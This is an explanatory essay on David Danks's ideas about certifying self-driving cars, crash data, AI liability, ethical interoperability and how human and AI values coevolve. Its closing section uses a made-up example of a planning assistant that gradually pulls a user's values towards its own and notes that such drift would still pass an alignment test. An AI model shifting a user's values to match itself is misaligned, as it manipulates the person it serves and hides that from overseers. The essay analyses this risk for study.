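The limit on p₁ gives a regulator a measurable boundary between permitted and forbidden contexts, which the 2018 proposal lacked. But the example is easy because one or two numbers describe what matters about the context. No one has a similar number for a street where a child might run out between parked cars. The 93% figure is also for a grid, and a real neighbourhood could differ from it in ways the designers had not thought of.

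Danks and a partly different group returned to these difficulties in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024). They described a drone that is first allowed to fly only over rural areas in daylight. It might later gain permission to fly at night or over towns, and lose that permission if its performance declined. They admitted that regulators could not yet run this kind of certification well. Simulators needed more realistic pedestrians, and laws were often too vague to give engineers a precise test. They warned that without large advances, dynamic certification could become a checklist that did little more than the "deploy and monitor" approach they wanted to replace.

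### What a crash record can show

London and Danks considered a claim such as "this AV has operated accident-free for two million miles" relatively uninformative, because it leaves out where and in what conditions the car drove. Much better data now exist. By June 2026, taxis run by the American company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, using police records and giving more weight to the places where its taxis drive most. In that comparison, its taxis had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

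Waymo has an interest in the result, but an independent study had similar findings. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police and compared their rate with that of human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes.

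| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Difference | IIHS: difference in all police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% (small sample) |
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

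The first three columns of figures come from Waymo, whose total also includes Atlanta. The last column covers earlier years and includes crashes that injured nobody, so its figures may differ from the others. Both studies rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so they are not fully independent. Waymo also raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

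These figures allow a rough test of the two-million-mile example. At the average human rate, a car would be in about 7.5 injury crashes over that distance, so a record with none would be strong evidence of better driving in those conditions. It would be much weaker evidence about serious injuries. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have about a two-in-three chance of covering two million miles without one. The table also supports London and Danks's main point, because the human injury rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. The same mileage without an injury crash would therefore be much stronger evidence of good driving in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

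A comparison with human drivers in the same places answers much of their objection, but only for those places. Waymo's figures exclude motorways and come from cities with little or no snow. They combine results from many software versions, and even 271 million miles are too few to show whether the cars reduce deaths. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) studied the same problem for an insurer setting a price when driverless taxis arrive in a new city such as Miami. Past crash rates do not show how to apply a record to different streets, and each software update may change the risk. Even where the taxis already operated, Jang's model gave a city's own record only 12% to 46% of the weight in estimating its crash rate.

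The data are even less informative about other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which does not require mileage but cannot show how often a company's cars crash. Crash rates also omit some dangerous behaviour, such as delaying an ambulance, which could lead to a death without a collision. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop driverless cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances.

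### Would staged approval cost lives?

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, each month of testing may allow injuries that the cars would have prevented. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers do. At that rate, if a regulator delayed 100 million miles of driving by these cars and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 310 more injury crashes.

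London and Danks acknowledged that their system would probably slow development, but argued that society accepts similar delays for drugs because harmful or useless drugs waste money and damage health, and patients cannot judge them themselves. Buyers can punish a company for an unreliable phone by choosing another brand, but a faulty car may kill someone before buyers can react. London and Danks thought the benefits would probably outweigh the delay, but they did not estimate its length.

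The argument for early release assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, which is what testing is meant to find out. Releasing Autoware.Universe early would have caused far more crashes than it prevented. The argument is much stronger once a company has a record like Waymo's, and a regulator could then do great harm by asking for too much evidence. For example, it could not reasonably demand proof that a car reduces deaths, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Staged approval can avoid this problem if the regulator accepts evidence about injuries and keeps monitoring deaths afterwards.

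London and Danks also took seriously the objection that pedestrians and other drivers, unlike people in a drug trial, never agree to take part in the experiment. They answered that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that a regulator could at least stop a test that was going badly. This would make the experiment safer, but the people exposed to it would still not have consented.

### Rules in the United States and Britain

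US federal policy in 2026 is to relax some equipment rules for autonomous vehicles while developing new rules for how they drive. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was also working on the driving requirements in July. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, expects to choose a set of driving competencies and assess them with objective, repeatable tests. This is close to the approach that London and Danks criticised in 2018, but the regulator also plans to consider where each system will drive and to track safety outcomes.

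The federal government also has a broader plan for expansion. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists putting safety first and cutting red tape among the strategy's aims. *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports plans for driverless-truck rules, interstate freight corridors and federal safety standards. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes the strategy as a path from limited to broader deployment. That sounds like staged approval, but it would match London and Danks's proposal only if each expansion depended on evidence from the one before. At present, Waymo itself decides, by its own criteria, whether a new version of its software is ready.

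Monitoring is further along. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report crashes, and the federal government introduced a similar rule in 2021. But companies do not have to report how many miles they drive, so regulators cannot calculate a crash rate for most of them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety concluded that the present system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion in self-driving cars.

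Britain is building a system with several permissions, which the law firm DWF described in *Clearing the road ahead* (2026). Type approval is meant to establish that a vehicle is safe before anyone deploys it. A company that runs vehicles with nobody in charge on board will need an operator's licence, and passenger services such as driverless taxis come under a permit scheme. The government responded to a consultation on those permits in April 2026, but many other details were still undecided in June. DWF warned that vehicles could meet technical standards and still be vulnerable in real traffic, which is close to London and Danks's complaint about performance standards.

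The operator's licence covers the people who run the service. London and Danks's definition of the ensemble includes hardware, software and limits of use, but not these people. Waymo's cars can request information from a remote human in unusual situations, so their safety depends partly on the company's staff.

### Should a car break the speed limit?

A regulator that approves a car also has to decide what counts as good driving, and obeying the law may not always be safest. Danks told The Cavalier Daily that a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit could endanger human drivers who exceed it. In that case, its designers must choose between a car that breaks the law and one they know is less safe. In the terms of Danks's work on bias, the car must deviate from either a legal or a moral standard.

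Waymo says it designs its cars to follow the speed limit, and they still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Danks could still be right, because the cars might be even safer if they sometimes matched the speed of traffic. Among injury crashes between vehicles, Waymo's smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, at 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at junctions. Rear-end crashes make up about half of the injury crashes that remain. Slow driving might contribute to them, but the figures do not show which vehicle hit the other or how fast either was going. They also leave out motorways, where the difference in speed might matter most.

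London and Danks's proposal suggests that a regulator could also keep a car off roads where most traffic runs well above the speed limit, just as it could confine the delivery truck to its airport routes. The car would then obey the limit without holding up faster traffic, but its passengers might need some of those roads. To allow the car on them, legislators would have to enforce the limit, raise it or let the car exceed it.

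## What does Danks advise on responsibility, regulation and changing human values?

Danks was one of the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, an April 2022 release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The committee advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the Secretary of Commerce to set it up, and NIST provides its staff support. Danks was still a member in May 2024, but a biography for the 2026 Tom Tom Festival describes him as a former member. He now serves on several advisory boards for industry, government and universities. *Dr. David Danks*, a profile by the Washington think tank CNAS, also lists an earlier post as chief ethicist of Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for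 Technology and Society.

Some of the committee's advice resembles Danks's own. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) on AI safety states that nobody can judge a system's safety from the model alone, because so much depends on where and how people use it. It cites a finding that 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked only at what a system could do, not at how people interacted with it or how it affected society. Its suggestions include pilots, staged release plans, and studies before and after release. These are close to the staged approval that Danks wanted for self-driving cars, but he was not among the six members named as contributors. A quorum of members approved the document, so it is evidence of the committee's position but not of his influence.

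NAIAC applied the same caution to catastrophic risk in its two-sentence statement *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), warning that arguments about existential risk should not distract people from the existing risks of AI or crowd out its opportunities. The statement does not indicate how likely Danks himself thinks a catastrophe is.

A committee working group also wrote a guide, NAIAC's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023), which did not represent the views of the full membership. The group advised matching each rule to a particular harm, because a remedy for one harm can make another worse. For example, a tax on energy-intensive computing might reduce pollution, but it would also make checking systems for errors more expensive.

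### When many people build one system

Many people may work on an AI system before it harms anyone. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists the excuses they can then give: the data scientists only chose the best metrics, the quality testers only confirmed that the system met its requirements, and the managers only relied on expert advice. Danks and a co-author described the same problem in 2024, using an example in which one team builds a model, another tests it and a third protects it from attack. If the system discriminates, the testers can say that they didn't build it, and the builders can say that their job was only to make it work.

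Danks and his co-author thought the main American guidance did not prevent this. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, divides the work into setting policies, identifying risks, measuring them and managing them. Companies divide their work differently, so nobody may be responsible for a task such as checking the risks from outside suppliers. They proposed a "joint accountability agreement", in which the teams or companies decide beforehand who is responsible for what. The teams or companies would also agree on ethical standards, a way to monitor the system and the consequences of breaking the agreement, which could range from correcting a small lapse to legal action over a serious one.

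Such an agreement would make it harder for the parties to make excuses, but only among those who sign it. Danks and his co-author admitted that it requires more trust and openness than competitors may have. A powerful company could also use it to push responsibility onto a weaker partner, and the people the system might injure would have no part in the negotiation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. A court or regulator could use those criteria to judge whether an agreement was fair.

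### The person who signs

In an April 2026 interview for UVA Today's *Who's responsible when AI makes mistakes?*, Danks warned that insisting a human always be accountable, a common answer to the problem, could make people "the perpetual scapegoats". He described radiologists who have to sign off every diagnosis an AI system makes but don't get the time to check it, so they take the blame for errors they had no real chance to catch.

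Danks would prefer to make the companies that create AI systems bear some of the liability. Countries already have product liability law, and a company that doesn't want the liability can negotiate over it in its contracts. He expects the issue to become urgent first with products such as self-driving cars and home robots. If a self-driving car has an accident while its owner is somewhere else, the law could hold the owner or the manufacturer liable, or require separate insurance for the car's driving system.

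He also thinks that liability will not be enough, because AI systems increasingly act in surprising ways without direct human prompting. He suggested that some systems may need a form of legal personhood, as corporations have, so that they can hold insurance or own property that a court could seize. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives a reason to consider this. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might keep working after its owner has gone, leaving an injured person with nobody else to sue.

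Personhood could make things worse when there is still a company behind the system. An AI system owns only what somebody gives it, so a company could put a risky agent into a legal shell with almost no money, and the shell would be liable instead of the company. A law could prevent this by requiring enough insurance to cover the likely damage. Insurers would then have to estimate that damage for systems that act in new ways, and they already struggle to price coverage for driverless taxis in a new city.

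Legal personhood would not settle who is morally responsible. In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem* (2024), Danks and a co-author compared the designers of AI with a God who creates beings that have wills of their own. They argued that if a self-driving taxi chose an option nobody expected, the action might be due mainly to the taxi's "will", in which case the taxi would be responsible. They could not agree on what should follow, such as whether the taxi company would be liable. Ryan, who holds that AI cannot bear responsibility at all, would deny that the taxi could be responsible. Holding the taxi responsible might also give a victim little comfort, since it can neither apologise sincerely nor pay compensation.

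### What a developer should have foreseen

Developers often make systems that other people can use for many purposes. In *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Trusilo and Danks apply the notion of reasonable foreseeability to such systems. They hold that everyone involved in making and running a system is morally responsible for the uses they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not intend them.

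Trusilo and Danks have applied this to civilian AI in war. A company that makes software for analysing photographs may not want an army to use it, but can foresee that one will. They suggest that developers test a system's capabilities from several perspectives, put a digital watermark in the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and monitor and report its use in conflicts. These steps could reduce a developer's moral responsibility. A watermark may help identify a model after someone has misused it, but it would not stop the misuse.

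A developer's responsibility for harm depends largely on how precisely they have to foresee it. Almost every misuse of a general-purpose system is foreseeable if described broadly enough, since somebody will always try to use it for fraud. But AI systems often fail in ways nobody has seen before, so developers would be responsible for almost nothing if they had to foresee the exact chain of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, rejects that requirement and argues that courts would misallocate responsibility if they excused a developer merely because the path to the harm was new or obscure.

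Rane (2026) pointed out in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people can't predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, and that those who could learn to, given enough time and money, currently have the least incentive. A company that tests thoroughly may increase its liability, because it can no longer claim ignorance. The standard therefore has to cover both what a company knew and what it would have found by testing properly.

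Suppose a taxi company used Qwen-3, which rarely stopped for pedestrians described as paralysed in the experiments on language models as drivers, and one of the company's cars hit a man in a wheelchair. The model's developer might say that it had made a general-purpose product, and the taxi company that it had relied on the developer. But some companies already use language models to make driving decisions, so the developer could foresee this use. Once Yoldas and colleagues had published their results, the taxi company could foresee the harm, even without knowing why the model behaved as it did. A joint accountability agreement could have assigned one of them to test for it. If the taxi company instead blamed a remote supervisor who had one second to step in, she would be in the same position as the radiologist.

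### Partners with different principles

Organisations that share an AI system may have different ethical rules. In 2022 Danks and Trusilo called this the challenge of "ethical interoperability". Two armies' radios are technically interoperable if they can communicate. An AI system is ethically interoperable if a partner can use it, or act on its results, without violating the partner's own principles.

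The problem can arise even within one country. In a US military exercise in 2020, an AI system run by the intelligence agencies found targets in satellite images and passed them through a command centre to army artillery in less than 20 seconds. The Department of Defense requires that people be able to switch off or disengage an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, but the intelligence agencies' principles did not include this requirement. The system could therefore satisfy the agencies' principles and still violate those of the army, which fired at the targets the system found.

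The partner could try to check the system itself, but Danks and Trusilo argued that it would rarely get enough information. Test scores don't show whether anyone can switch the system off, because that depends on how the organisation using it has arranged its work. Some principles also cover how developers tested the system years earlier, which a description of those arrangements may leave out. A complete history would be enough, but armies and intelligence agencies will almost never share one, even with allies.

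They proposed that partners first agree on a zone of systems and uses that are very unlikely to violate anyone's principles. The organisation that owns a system would then certify that it falls within the zone, without revealing how it works. What matters here is the risk of breaking a principle, which is different from the risk of causing harm:

| System | Could it cause serious physical harm? | Is it likely to violate a partner's principles? |
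|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting with suitable explanations and unbiased errors | No | No |
| Aegis, which helps warships defend themselves | Yes | No, because people can understand and control it |
| A biased and opaque tool for choosing whom to promote | No | Yes |

Danks's recommendation of self-certification is surprising, because he wanted a regulator of self-driving cars to see data from every stage of development. He and Trusilo gave two reasons to expect honesty: the owner has to check the system against its own principles anyway, and an ally caught lying would damage a valuable relationship. These reasons are weaker in business, where a customer may have little power over a large supplier. For companies, Danks and Trusilo suggested that professional and trade bodies define the zones and that contracts include penalties for false certificates.

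The zones are also least useful for the issues that partners disagree about most. Allies can easily agree on weather forecasts, but agreeing on targeting is harder. Danks and Trusilo thought the army could probably meet its own requirement in the artillery case by monitoring the intelligence system closely, even without direct control. But with less than 20 seconds between the image and the artillery, a soldier might have no more chance to catch an error than the radiologist has.

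They wanted to prevent "ethical outsourcing", in which an organisation gets a partner to do what its own rules forbid. Danks returned to this in a public lecture reported in UC San Diego Today's *Creating AI That Helps, Not Harms*. He said organisations with systems of governance can still fail ethically, because a rule that binds one organisation may not bind the partner it hires.

### Does regulation help innovation?

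In 2025, Danks rejected the idea that safety holds back innovation. He said in UC San Diego Today's *AI Creeps Closer to Human Agency* that "ample research" shows that constraints, including regulation, increase innovation, though he did not name any of this research. He added that safe design takes a little extra time at first but makes later development cheaper and faster.

The claim that constraints increase innovation is plausible for some constraints. A rule that sets a goal and leaves the method open, like the requirement that the delivery drone avoid a crash, gives engineers a reason to look for new methods. But re-evaluating a self-driving car after every change, as London and Danks proposed, would make each improvement slower and more expensive. The added safety can justify this, but it is hard to reconcile with the general claim.

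Danks's point about cost is also separate from the case for regulation. If fixing problems early always saved companies money, they would have a good reason to do it without a law, though they might still not do it. Danks told UVA Today that much of the talk of a race in AI comes from the companies themselves and does not reflect real economic pressure, so they may be hurrying against their own interests. But a company can also save money by releasing a product early if other people bear most of the harm. Regulation is most useful there, and in that case it does cost the company money.

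In the same 2025 interview, Danks said that "right now, we have no regulation or governance". Taken literally, this was wrong, since California and the federal government already had crash-reporting rules for self-driving cars. It also conflicts with his public lecture, in which he called it a myth that AI was growing without control and said "there's an enormous amount of AI governance going on". In the lecture, he described forms of governance ranging from peer pressure, through funding and technical standards, to official rules, and mentioned federal investigations of discrimination by AI in hiring.

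He may have meant that the United States had no general law on AI, which would fit his support at HumanX for regulating the release of AI agents. Even so, his remark fits 2026 less well, at least for vehicles, because the United States and Britain are both working on new rules for driverless cars. NIST's framework for managing AI risk is also a form of governance, though companies can ignore it. The existence of rules doesn't show that they are adequate, but it weakens Danks's argument that the country is nowhere near the point where regulation could slow progress, because the effect of regulation now depends on which rules a company faces and what they cost.

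Danks is concerned about AI agents because they can affect the world without a human in between. He told UC San Diego Today that humans remain the most autonomous beings on the planet but that the technology is "approaching real agency". He also called AI "just code". These remarks are compatible if agency depends on what a system can do, but they leave open whether he thinks such a system could have interests of its own.

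### When the values move

Danks told UVA Today that the most important step people can take together is to understand what they want AI to do. His newest project is about how AI may change what people want, which would make this harder. According to UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* (2026), he will receive $1 million over three years to study how human and AI values coevolve. The money comes from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

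*Philosopher Among New AI2050 Senior Fellows* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the reasoning behind Danks's project. Earlier technologies changed people's values, so AI probably will too. AI systems also learn from people and adapt to them, so people and AI are likely to change each other. Designers who look only at people's present goals will miss this process. Danks plans to produce a theory of how values change and practical guidance for designing and governing AI.

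A made-up example shows why this is a problem for anyone who wants to align AI with people's present values. Suppose an assistant helps a woman plan her days, and each of them gives convenience a weight between 0 and 1 relative to other values. She starts at 0.40, while the assistant acts as if the right weight were 0.80. Each month, the assistant learns from her and moves its weight 30% of the way towards hers, while she gets used to its suggestions and moves her weight 10% of the way towards its weight.

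| Month | Her weight on convenience | The assistant's weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.608 | 0.144 |
| In the long run | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A test that compared the assistant with her values at the end would show perfect alignment, but it would not show that a quarter of the original gap closed because she changed. If the two rates were swapped, they would both end at 0.70, and the assistant would pass the same test even though she had done most of the adapting.

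Designers could hold the assistant to her original values to avoid this, but people have good reasons to change their minds, and an assistant that never adjusted would eventually serve her badly. If designers aim at her future values instead, the assistant can succeed by changing those values, so the target no longer limits what it does. Designers could also ask whether she would approve of the change if she knew how it had come about. That would rule out some manipulation, but the assistant may also have influenced the values she uses to judge.

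Coevolution also complicates Danks's account of trust, because that account depends on the truster's own values. If a patient distrusts a medical program because the blood tests it requires are inconvenient, its makers could win her trust by making the tests easier, or the program might gradually make her care less about convenience. Either way, her trust would match her values. Someone would need a record of what she valued before she started using the program to tell whether it had earned that trust.
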